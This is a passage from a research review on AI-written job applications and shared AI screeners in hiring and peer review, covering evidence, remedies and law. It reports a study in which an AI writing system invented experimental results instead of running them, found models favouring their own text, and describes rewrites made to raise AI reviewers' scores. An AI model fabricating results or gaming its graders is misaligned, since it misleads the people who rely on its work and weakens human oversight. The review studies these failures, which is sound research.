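Access to the AI tool raised the average overlap between a worker's cover letters and the job posts by 19%. Many workers with access seldom used the tool, but using it more than doubled the overlap, according to the estimates. Workers who had tailored their letters least beforehand gained the most, so the letters became a weaker signal of effort.

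The benefit to applicants is less certain. Access raised the chance of a callback (here, a private message from the employer) by 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.4%. That estimate depends heavily on the two groups having followed the same trend, and small differences between their trends could remove the effect.

Employers' response was clearer. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The change appeared within a month. The decline was about 51% among employers who had hired on the platform before and 29% among those who had not, perhaps because experienced employers noticed that the letters had changed. These figures compare the whole market before and after the launch, so GPT-4 may also have contributed.

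The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some workers who did not use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead, which the data would not capture. But employers could not see who had used the tool, so other applicants' use of AI probably made tailoring less useful even for workers who wrote their own letters.

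Workers sent more than three-quarters of the AI-drafted letters within a minute, but letters that they edited for longer were more likely to win the job. Cui and colleagues caution that the editing may not have caused this, since workers may spend more time on jobs that suit them.

### The same number of hires, but different people

Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled or in the prices workers charged. This can fit with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, because losing a signal changes whom employers hire more than whether they hire anyone. If 30 of every 100 hires came from the most able fifth of workers, a 19% fall would reduce that to about 24, and workers outside that fifth would get the other six jobs. In the simulation, the share of jobs filled fell only from 40.9% to 40.2%, which would be hard to notice in weekly data.

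The findings on prices are harder to reconcile. The simulation predicts a 5% fall, but Cui and colleagues saw none in the five months after the launch. Part of the signal had survived, and workers may need longer to change what they charge. Employers had also found a partial substitute in workers' reputation scores, which summarise past reviews on the platform. The link between these scores and callbacks grew 22% stronger.

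Reputation may be a poor replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other facts employers could see explained only about 3% of the differences in ability between workers. But neither study found much change in how often workers completed the jobs they won. If employers were choosing much weaker programmers, more jobs should have failed, unless AI coding help also made those programmers better at the work. The model predicts a shift towards less able workers, but neither study has observed it directly.

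### Writing help that makes applicants clearer

Better writing can also help employers by making an applicant's real strengths easier to see. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers’ resumes increases hires*, call this the clarity view and contrast it with the signalling view, in which good writing is itself evidence of ability. If the signalling view is right, writing help should lead employers to hire people who then disappoint them.

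A 2023 working paper by van Inwegen (now Wiles), Munyikwa and Horton reports an experiment on 480,948 people registering for the first time on an online labour market in June and July 2021, before ChatGPT was released. A random half received software that underlined errors in their profiles and suggested corrections. They were 8% more likely to get a job, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 13%. Employers later rated them 8.84 out of 10 on average, almost exactly the same as the workers who had no help. The experiment found no sign of a drop in quality among the extra people hired, though it could have missed a small one.

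This is consistent with the Freelancer results. The software corrected text that people had already written for a profile they used in every application, while the AI Bid Writer produces a new letter for each job. Galdin and Silbert found that, before ChatGPT, employers valued job-specific tailoring but put no clear value on general qualities such as clean English. An error-free profile may simply be easier to read, whereas a tailored letter used to show that the applicant had studied the job.

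The 8% gain is also relative to people who did not have help. Some of the extra jobs may otherwise have gone to other applicants, and the experiment did not measure how many. If everyone had the software, the average gain could be smaller.

*Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports an experiment on cover letters written with ChatGPT. In spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities had an hour to write a letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the four firms, who did not know about the two groups, rated the ChatGPT group's letters higher, and weaker applicants gained most. But the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview students from that group, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. ChatGPT improved standard parts such as the introduction,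 while recruiters cared more about why the applicant wanted the job. It also removed grammatical errors but used longer words, so the letters were no clearer overall.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of the same letters and did no better than chance at identifying those written with ChatGPT. When the researchers told recruiters which letters were written with ChatGPT, the recruiters gave higher marks to the best letters written without it. Strong writers would therefore benefit from proving that they had not used AI, but they cannot do so with the letter alone.

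### When employers use AI to write the job post

Applicants also read signals from employers, and a long, detailed job post used to suggest that an employer was serious about hiring. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) describes a mid-2023 experiment on an online labour market with 181,962 employers who were starting their first job post. A randomly chosen group could describe the job in a sentence or two and have a language model draft the full post, and about three-quarters of them did.

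In the later results, reported in MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, employers with the tool were 19% more likely to publish a post and spent 44% less time writing, but their posts were 15% less likely to lead to a hire. The increase in posts and the lower hiring rate roughly cancel out (1.19 × 0.85 ≈ 1.01), and the number of hires did not rise. Some of the additional posts came from employers who only wanted to see who was available. The drafts were also more generic, describing an experienced go-getter where an employer might have named two programming languages. Wiles and Horton (2025) estimate in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* that the cost to jobseekers per post was six times the value of the time employers saved.

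Generic job posts probably also make cover letters less informative. A letter can show that the applicant understood the job only if the post describes it, and a model can write a letter that matches a post's stock phrases without any information about the applicant.

### More applications for each job

By making applications easier to write, AI should also make it easier to apply for more jobs, and recent figures show that employers are receiving more applications. *Graduates apply for school-leavers jobs as hiring dries up* (Brooks, 2026) reports an average of 141 applications per graduate job in the UK, up from 86 in 2023. In *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026), LinkedIn's Dan Shapero compares current numbers with those before the pandemic and describes a "sea of applicants" who "look pretty similar".

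AI is only part of the reason applications have increased. Burleigh also reports that monthly hiring in the US is close to a ten-year low outside the pandemic, and Hogarth and McCartney describe a slowdown in UK recruitment. People who cannot find work apply for more jobs whether or not they use AI. On Freelancer, the average number of applications per coding job more than doubled after ChatGPT's release, from 29 to 63. But Cui and colleagues saw no large jump when the AI Bid Writer arrived, possibly because the platform limits how many applications each worker can send in a month.

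More competition also raises the independence baseline, which is the chance that an applicant would be rejected everywhere if employers decided independently. If each job has one place, an average applicant's chance of getting it is about 1.2% when 86 people apply and 0.7% when 141 do. Someone who sends 50 applications would then have a 56% chance of getting nothing with 86 applicants per job, and a 70% chance with 141.

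### Interviews, and mistaken suspicion

Employers have responded partly by interviewing more. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports a Greenhouse poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. Of those polled, 57% had added another interview with a person and 52% used structured interviews run by AI. Greenhouse sells recruiting software, so it has an interest in the second figure. Figures on any move to tests or referrals are scarcer.

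An extra interview with a person lets applicants show what a cover letter no longer can. An AI interview may do the same, but many employers could end up screening applicants with the same AI interviewer. Using AI to interview may also affect who applies. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, about a quarter fewer took part when they were told that AI would match them with employers.

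In the Greenhouse poll, 34% of respondents said they often screened out legitimate candidates because an application looked fake or AI-generated. If recruiters can identify ChatGPT letters no better than by guessing, as the Dutch experiment suggests, many of these rejections have little to do with how the candidate wrote the application. Recruiters who guess may at least suspect different candidates, while employers that relied on the same detection software would be more likely to suspect the same ones.

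### What a track record does to newcomers

When employers give less weight to letters and more to past work, workers with good reviews gain and able newcomers lose most, because a letter was one of the few ways newcomers could show ability without a work history. After ChatGPT's release, 84% of the workers who applied for coding jobs in Galdin and Silbert's data had never won a job on the platform. Writing help may have got some newcomers their first job in 2021, when few competitors had it and employers still treated good writing as a sign of ability. It helps less once employers expect everyone to have it. Outside such platforms, a graduate applying for a first job has no reviews, so employers may turn to signals such as the name of a university or a previous internship.

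Relying on a track record can also make employers' decisions more alike, because a worker writes a new letter for each job but every employer sees the same reputation score. Suppose that the score and the letter initially each account for half the variation in an employer's ratings of workers, and that the quality of one letter is unrelated to that of the next. Two employers' ratings of the same workers then have a correlation of 0.5. If the weight on letters falls by 52% and the weight on reputation rises by 22%, as Cui and colleagues found for callbacks, the correlation rises to 0.87. Real employers consider much else, including price, so the actual change would be smaller. But this effect can occur without a shared AI model, and one unfair early review could count against a worker with every later employer.

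Employers on Freelancer share an algorithm that ranks applications by reputation, not by the text of proposals, which people still judge. Experienced employers gave less weight to tailored letters within a month of the AI Bid Writer's launch, but a language-model screener might not adjust in this way. The screeners that Pagan and colleagues tested rewarded resemblance to the job advertisement, which a writer model can now produce with almost no effort from the applicant. Unless someone changes its instructions or training, a screener could keep rewarding that resemblance long after the resemblance has stopped predicting who will do the job well.

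## Remedies tested and the law on hiring algorithms

Xu and colleagues tested two ways to weaken a model's preference for its own text. In the first, they changed the screening instructions, which an employer can do in a minute. They told three models to judge only the content of each résumé and not to "consider or infer" whether a human or an AI had written it. In the second, each model voted alongside two small Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, that had shown little preference for their own text.

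The table gives each screener's bias towards its own summaries over the applicants', in percentage points. The last column is calculated with two coin flips in place of the small models.

| Screener | No remedy | Told to ignore authorship | Vote with two small models | Vote with two coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 | 36 |

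The instruction is easy to add, but it made a large difference only for Llama. GPT-4o still chose its own summary in about 80% of pairs. The test also compared each model's text only with the applicant's, so it doesn't show whether the instruction weakens a shared preference among several screeners for one model's writing.

### Why the vote needs an accuracy test

The vote reduced bias more, but two coin flips would achieve much of the same reduction. GPT-4o alone chose its own summary in 91% of pairs. If two coin flips were added to its vote, they would match half the time and decide the result, favoring each summary equally often. The other half of the time they would differ, and GPT-4o's vote would decide. Overall, the panel would choose GPT-4o's summary 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 70.5% of the time, a bias of 41 points.

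The real panels had less bias than that, but the small models could have produced this result without judging well. If they had no preference between the summaries but agreed with each other 63% of the time, GPT-4o would decide only 37% of pairs, and the bias would fall to 30 points (0.37 × 82). They might agree that often because both tended to pick whichever summary came first.

Adding coin flips to the vote weakens good judgment as much as it weakens bias. If GPT-4o picked the better-qualified of two candidates 90% of the time, a panel of GPT-4o and two coins would pick that person only 70% of the time. Xu and colleagues report only how the vote affects bias. Before adopting this method, an employer should test how often the panel picks the better candidate when one is clearly more qualified.

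Showing the screener the whole CV may be a safer remedy. In the experiment by Pagan and colleagues, this greatly reduced the writer model's influence without narrowing the gap between strong and weaker candidates.

### Remedies for shared screening

If every employer gave the same model the same instruction, they would all still reject the same people. Other remedies are meant to make employers' decisions less alike or to reduce the errors employers share.

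| Remedy | Effect on employers' decisions | Effect on preferences for certain models' text | Who has a reason to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model at each employer | Less alike | Each screener may favour different text, but any shared preference remains | An employer that can find a tool about as good as its rivals' |
| One combined score for all employers | Just as alike, with fewer errors | Dilutes self-preference much more than shared preference | A vendor that can charge for the extra accuracy |
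| A separate lottery at each employer | Less alike for applicants near the cutoff | A small bonus for style changes an applicant's odds instead of deciding the result | Mainly applicants, who cannot introduce it |
| Varied post-training data | Possibly less alike | Possibly weaker | Model developers, if customers ask for it |

Only varied post-training might also make applicants' texts less alike, because the models that applicants write with go through post-training too.

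**Different models.** In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, far fewer applicants went without an interview when firms used different language models than when they all shared one. How much accuracy is lost depends on how much worse the alternatives are. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to create some variety, because a firm whose rivals all use one tool can look for good people whom that tool misses. They reason that a shared tool will last only if it is so accurate that newcomers would have little to gain. But in the two-firm model described earlier, each firm preferred the shared ranking even though both would have done better without it. An employer may also not know which model its rivals' vendors use. Creel and Hellman suggest legally barring any one company or its algorithm from dominating hiring across a whole sector.

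**A combined score.** Hedden and Raghavan call a score that merges many screeners an ensemble. In their simulations it produced the best hires, but each screener's errors were independent. Averaging ten independent estimates cuts the typical error by 68%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.65, as Kim and colleagues measured for language models, averaging ten cuts it by only 17%. (Errors in the human ratings probably inflate that correlation, so the real benefit may be larger.)

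A combined score also requires someone to collect all the information. In one of Hedden and Raghavan's examples, one screener uses a personality test and another uses applicants' social media posts. Each source adds little to the other, so a central designer may not pay for both. And if each employer interviews a fixed number of people, employers using a combined score will still all interview the same applicants, however accurate the score is.

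Jain and colleagues propose a partial lottery. For example, an employer with 400 applicants and 100 interview slots could interview the 50 highest scorers and fill the other 50 slots by a draw among the next 100. Higher scorers in the draw would have better odds.

If 20 such employers all use the same ranking without a lottery, 300 of the 400 applicants get no interview. If each employer holds its own draw, nearly everyone ranked from 51 to 150 gets at least one interview, and the number with none falls to about 250. The draws have to be separate, because if one vendor drew once and sent the result to all 20 employers, 300 people would again get no interview. Even separate draws do not help a good applicant whom the shared screener ranks 200th.

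Jain and colleagues measure how much a partial lottery lowers the share of chosen people who turn out as the decision-maker hoped. In their simulations, a lottery that lowered this share by about 2 percentage points cut systemic exclusion by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers. They also used Swiss records to predict who would stay unemployed for at least a year. Of the quarter of people rated most likely to, 63.3% did. Filling half the places by lottery lowered the share of correct choices by 0.8 percentage points.

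The lottery can also focus on people for whom the model's prediction is uncertain. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. Everyone selected by all 11 got a place, and the others' odds rose with the number of versions that selected them. With one type of model, the loss was 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 when the same amount of randomness was applied near the cutoff.

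This disadvantage falls on the employer, while much of the benefit goes to applicants whom other employers would also have rejected. In return, the employer learns how people it would normally have screened out perform. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study by Li and colleagues, based on a Fortune 500 company's hiring data, in which an algorithm that gave a bonus to candidates it was unsure about chose a more diverse group than algorithms that always chose the candidates with the highest estimates. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that recruiters would willingly accept worse candidates today in order to learn, although they note that large online platforms already run experiments of this kind.

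**Varied post-training.** The case for this remedy rests on the experiment by Bone and colleagues, in which post-training made models from ten organisations agree more about whom to reject, so having separate developers does not produce much variety by default. Training models to disagree about qualifications would make them worse screeners, so it is more promising to target the penalty that post-training added against older candidates. The experiment did not test different training data, so it is unknown how much accuracy would be lost. Developers also have little reason to vary post-training, because an employer choosing a model can see how accurate it is but not how often it repeats other models' mistakes.

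### US discrimination law

Under US disparate-impact law, an employer can be liable for a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if the employer did not intend this. The employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it. To detect such exclusion, US guidelines apply the four-fifths test to each job separately, as Bommasani and colleagues did with the pymetrics records.

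In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue.

The four-fifths test offers little protection to applicants who used a writer model the screener doesn't favour. Suppose a screener passes 60% of applicants who used a favoured model and 40% of everyone else, and that 60% of men and 40% of women used it. The screener then passes 52% of men and 48% of women. The women's rate is 92% of the men's, well above four-fifths, although people who didn't use the favoured model pass only two-thirds as often as people who did.

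New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent audit, which compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, but does not have to check whether the tool rejects the same people at each one. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that violations carry penalties of up to $1,500 a day, but that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement. It also reports that since October 2026 a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

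### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent US lawsuit over a shared screener is against Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, says its screening blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him, according to Hale (2026) in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*. In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants join a collective age-discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge allowed claims under California law to continue, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

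Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November. Workday asks the judge to break up the age collective in one, and in the other opposes wider classes that could include millions of applicants alleging race, sex, age or disability discrimination. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

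Workday argues in part that its customers do not share one screener. It says two companies built the three disputed features with different training data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. The pymetrics records show that repeated rejection can occur even when most positions have their own model. But the employers' settings affect whether thousands of applicants have enough in common to sue together.

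Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison cannot show whether the feature raised the rejection rate, because it covers only the plaintiffs rather than all applicants, and people who join a lawsuit over rejection have mostly been rejected. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case did not include it.

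### New rules in Colorado and California

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that required users of AI systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement of the law on 27 April 2026. In May the state replaced it with a law mainly about notice. The new duties start on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires an employer to tell applicants if software will materially influence its decision. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer must explain the software's role and how to request its name, version and developer. The applicant can also ask a person to reconsider, where this is "commercially reasonable". Employers must keep compliance records for at least three years.

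These disclosures could help a rejected applicant discover that several employers used the same tool. But they may not reveal which language model the tool uses, and that model can differ between customers of the same vendor, as it does at Talenteria.

Enforcement may be light at first. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), says that the act creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030 the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation if it can be corrected. The detailed rules were still in draft in October, when the attorney general's department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this promise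 does not bind future enforcement.

California's rules take effect on the same day but cover fewer hiring systems. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only if software makes a decision without human involvement, so they don't cover a system if a qualified reviewer considers the evidence and can change the result. Colorado's law can apply even when software only assists the reviewer. California normally requires a way to opt out or appeal to a person, but it exempts tools used solely to assess whether someone can do a job, provided the tools work and do not unlawfully discriminate.

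### European rules and what no audit measures

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers of such systems will have to check their data for bias, keep automatic logs and allow human oversight. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed these duties, and hiring software now has to comply from 2 December 2027.

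None of these US or European rules requires anyone to measure how often different employers reject the same people, or to record which model wrote an application. The EU act comes closest to the second, because it requires developers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. But the mark does not have to name the model, and it may not survive an applicant's edits.

Xu and colleagues recommend that outside auditors add self-preference tests to their checks on hiring systems. An auditor could have several models rewrite the same résumés and compare the scores, without needing to know who wrote any real application. The test should include models other than the screener's own, or it would miss preferences that models share.

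Repeated rejection is harder to measure because an employer's records show whom it turned down, but not what happened to those people elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues could follow applicants between employers because one vendor held all the records, and they call for new ways to give independent researchers such access. To measure repeated rejection across employers that use different vendors, a regulator would have to match applicants across companies or send the same test applications through each vendor's software.

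## What shared models in selection mean for AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers, their users or society want. Developers mostly test for alignment one model at a time. Hiring suggests that such tests could miss failures in the market the models form together, even if every model passes its own evaluation.

If three screeners each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, all three reject one qualified applicant in 1,000 when their errors are independent, and one in ten when they make the same errors. Each screener's error rate is the same in either case, so testing one screener alone can't reveal whether the three share errors.

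Evidence from hiring supports part of this claim. Bone and colleagues found that post-training made models better at matching candidates to jobs but also more likely to reject the same people. In the pymetrics records, repeated rejection was more common than it would be if the decisions were independent. Neither study shows that the people rejected everywhere were good candidates. The evidence that shared screeners lead to worse hires comes from mathematical models and simulations, and applying any of these findings to AI systems outside hiring is an analogy.

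According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), the risks of several AI agents interacting "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". Shared screening errors are easier to predict because they can occur without any interaction between different employers' screeners. An evaluator could give every screener the same applications, record the result for each applicant rather than only an average, and count the applicants whom every screener rejects. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues similarly ask for benchmark scores to be published with models' answers to individual questions.

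### Mistakes that capable models share

Goel and colleagues study what they call AI oversight, in which language models grade other models' answers or label the data used to train them. To measure how alike two models are, they developed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which they calculate from multiple-choice questions in three steps:

1. Observed agreement is the chance that both models pick the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options, averaged over all questions.
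2. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If their accuracies are a and b and each question has n options, it equals ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) ÷ (n − 1). The second term covers cases in which both models are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option.
3. CAPA is (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance). A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would.

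On ten-option questions, two models with 60% accuracy would agree 38% of the time by chance, and two with 80% accuracy would agree 64% of the time. If the first pair actually agrees on 65% of questions and the second on 80%, both pairs have a CAPA of 0.44. The second pair agrees more often only because its models are more accurate.

The researchers applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models had higher scores, so their agreement grew by more than their accuracy alone would explain. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which fits Bone and colleagues' findings on post-training.

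CAPA also counts agreement on right answers, so a positive score does not prove that models share mistakes. If two models always answer the easy half of a test correctly, and each has an independent 60% chance of answering each hard question correctly, their CAPA is 0.125 even though their errors on the hard questions are unrelated. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly with difficulty and concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend.

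A follow-up paper, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), counts only shared wrong answers. For each question, it also uses other models to estimate how often two models would choose the same wrong answer anyway, and subtracts that estimate. This helps identify unusually similar pairs. But the mistakes that nearly all models make harm applicants most, and the subtraction removes them.

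### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, since accurate models resemble one another. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

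In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. One likely reason is that a judge without an answer key will accept mistakes it would have made itself.

Using a different company's model as the judge may therefore not be enough to avoid bias. If an employer uses a second model to check its screening model's decisions, the second model could approve errors that it would also make. The experiment found a correlation but did not establish a cause, and its questions had right answers, whereas a candidate's suitability is partly a matter of opinion.

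*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors also correlate with those of decision models, another kind of AI judge. This could be because the models share assumptions from training, or because the human raters whose marks defined the right answers followed unwritten conventions. The data fit either explanation, and the résumé test by Elliot Kim and colleagues has the same problem.

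### One model working for both sides

An applicant may ask a model to write the strongest possible case for an interview, while an employer asks the same model to tell strong applicants from weak ones. The model can serve each of them well and still leave the employer knowing less about applicants than before.

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 interviews, and only the best 20 could write a good letter unaided. If applicants wrote their own letters, the employer would interview those 20. If everyone uses a writer model and all the letters are equally good, the employer must choose at random and will interview an average of four of the best 20. Yet none of the other 80 applicants would have done better by writing alone, and a screener that rates every letter as good is correct. Asking each user whether the model had helped would not reveal the problem.

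Requiring the model to be honest would not solve this either, because every letter could be true. A writer model could preserve more information by asking applicants for details of their work instead of repeating the job advertisement. But if the screener rewards repetition, as those Pagan and colleagues tested did, this could put the applicant at a disadvantage, and the best approach for the user would differ from the best one for the market.

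Tailored proposals became a weaker signal on Freelancer, which supports part of this argument. But people judged those proposals, so the evidence does not show what happens when models both write and screen applications.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It simulated academic publishing, using DeepSeek models both to write research papers and to review them. The study first tested the reviewer on 100 papers written by people. The reviewer correctly predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper 73.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with those of human reviewers.

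The researchers then compared AI-written papers with human ones on the same topics. The reviewer scored the AI paper higher in 66% of pairs and the human paper higher in 26%. To save time, the writing system had predicted experimental results instead of running experiments, so the reviewer often preferred papers with invented results to papers reporting real research. In a small check of 15 pairs, human annotators tended to prefer the human papers. The reviewer had done reasonably well on human papers but became unreliable once a model was also writing the papers.

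### Feedback from screeners to writers

If screeners reward a certain style, applicants have a reason to adopt it. Later models trained on the resulting text may then use that style more often and reward it more strongly. Researchers have measured the first steps of this process in peer review.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave language models 60 conference papers, each with an AI-written review, and told them to rewrite the papers. The models ran no new experiments, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Across 24 combinations of instructions, writer model and reviewer model, rewriting raised a paper's score by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

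The papers also became more alike, with the average similarity between two papers' abstracts and introductions rising from 0.497 to 0.529. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more frequent use of "robust" and "suggests", but some rewrites added interpretations that the results did not support. In *LLM-REVal*, human annotators also thought that revisions based on AI reviews had improved papers, so higher scores after a rewrite do not always come from exploiting the reviewer.

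Neither experiment trained a new model on the rewritten papers, so neither measured whether the favoured style becomes stronger in the next generation of models. Goel and colleagues did train models on labels produced by other models, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, but they measured accuracy rather than writing style. The trained model improved more when it was less similar to the model that supplied the labels. If models become more similar, they may therefore gain less from training on one another's labels.

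A style could enter training even if no developer collects real cover letters. If developers use a language model to grade examples of good writing, the grader's preferences can influence the next model. In hiring, there is separate evidence that screeners reward certain features, that tailoring increased after ChatGPT's release, and that newer models made résumés more alike. It is still a hypothesis that these effects form a self-reinforcing loop.

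### Peer review as a second market

Academic peer review is also a selection market. Conferences publish many of its records, so researchers can link each paper to its reviews and estimate whether AI helped write either.

The estimates depend on the detection software. Baumann and colleagues use labels that mark 21% of 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as AI-generated. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on reviews of about 600 papers from that conference. One classified 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and the other 5%, largely because they differed in how they classified human-written reviews polished by AI.

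*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined whether AI-assisted reviewers prefer AI-assisted papers. The table shows average scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, on a ten-point scale.

| | Reviewer without detected AI help | Reviewer with AI help | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper without detected AI help | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| Paper with AI help | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviewers were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and that a larger share of AI-assisted papers were weak. This may be why AI-assisted reviewers seem to give AI-assisted papers an extra 0.38 points. In comparisons between different reviews of the same paper, the extra fell to 0.10 points, which could be due to chance. Among accepted papers, there was no clear preference.

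Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o had a different fault, giving nearly every paper a 6 or a 7 whatever its quality. Such a reviewer can make selection worse even without favouring AI writing, because it hardly separates good papers from bad ones. Sharma and colleagues could not identify which model had helped with each text, so their data do not rule out a model's preference for its own writing.

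### Better reviewers, less varied panels

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that good individual judges can form a poor panel. In the study, 45 scientists rated individual criticisms in human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper.

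But AI reviewers repeated one another more than human reviewers did. Pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for human reviewers.

This sevenfold gap is partly due to the length of the reviews. AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and human ones about nine. Two reviewers who list the same four criticisms match in 4 of 16 possible pairs of criticisms, or 25%, while two who list the same nine match in 9 of 81, or 11%. After adjusting for length, AI reviewers repeated each other roughly three times as much as human reviewers did. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI reviewer changed the variety of criticisms very little, so the loss of variety comes mainly from using several AI reviewers together.

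King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure in the study. They say they did not measure the collective consequences of switching to AI reviewers. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that a language model judged the reviews. The judge came from a different company from Claude's, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this may not remove the bias. In King and Worthington's study, former journal editors who compared a sample of the reviews also preferred the AI ones.

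Limited help from AI may have little effect on decisions. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some reviewers at another conference, ICML 2026, either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Acceptance rates under the two policies differed by half a percentage point. But 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, and neither policy let models judge the papers. Similar acceptance rates also do not show whether reviewers who were allowed to use models were more likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

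AI reviewers differ in some of their preferences. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), none of the models marked down papers that disclosed AI assistance, but some lowered their scores if an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. An author who disclosed this could score higher with one model than with another.

### Hiring in two broader accounts of AI risk

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among AI systems into miscoordination, where systems with compatible goals fail to work together; conflict, where their goals differ; and collusion, where they cooperate in ways people do not want.

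Hiring fits some of these categories. Employers fail to coordinate when their software sends them all after the same candidates and jobs stay empty as a result. Applicants are in conflict when they use models to compete for the same interview. A screener that favours text from its own model can have an effect like collusion, even though the writer and the screener have made no agreement. Shared errors can occur without any of these. The same applicant can be rejected everywhere even when each screener follows its employer's instructions and does not respond to any other system.

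Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors. Two of them, selection pressures and information asymmetries, fit hiring well. Screeners pressure applicants to adopt whichever style succeeds, and applicants know more about their own abilities than employers do.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy and other social systems as AI takes on more of their work, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe without any hostile AI or sudden technical advance. Hiring shows how such a process might begin. Models write more of what applicants send, and the ICO thinks software probably makes some hiring decisions largely on its own.

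The evidence from hiring does not show that people have lost the ability to change course. On Freelancer, employers gave less weight to tailored letters within a month of the AI Bid Writer's launch. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Correlated failure in hiring could occur with existing models, so it does not depend on that assumption.

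### Why a shared system might be better

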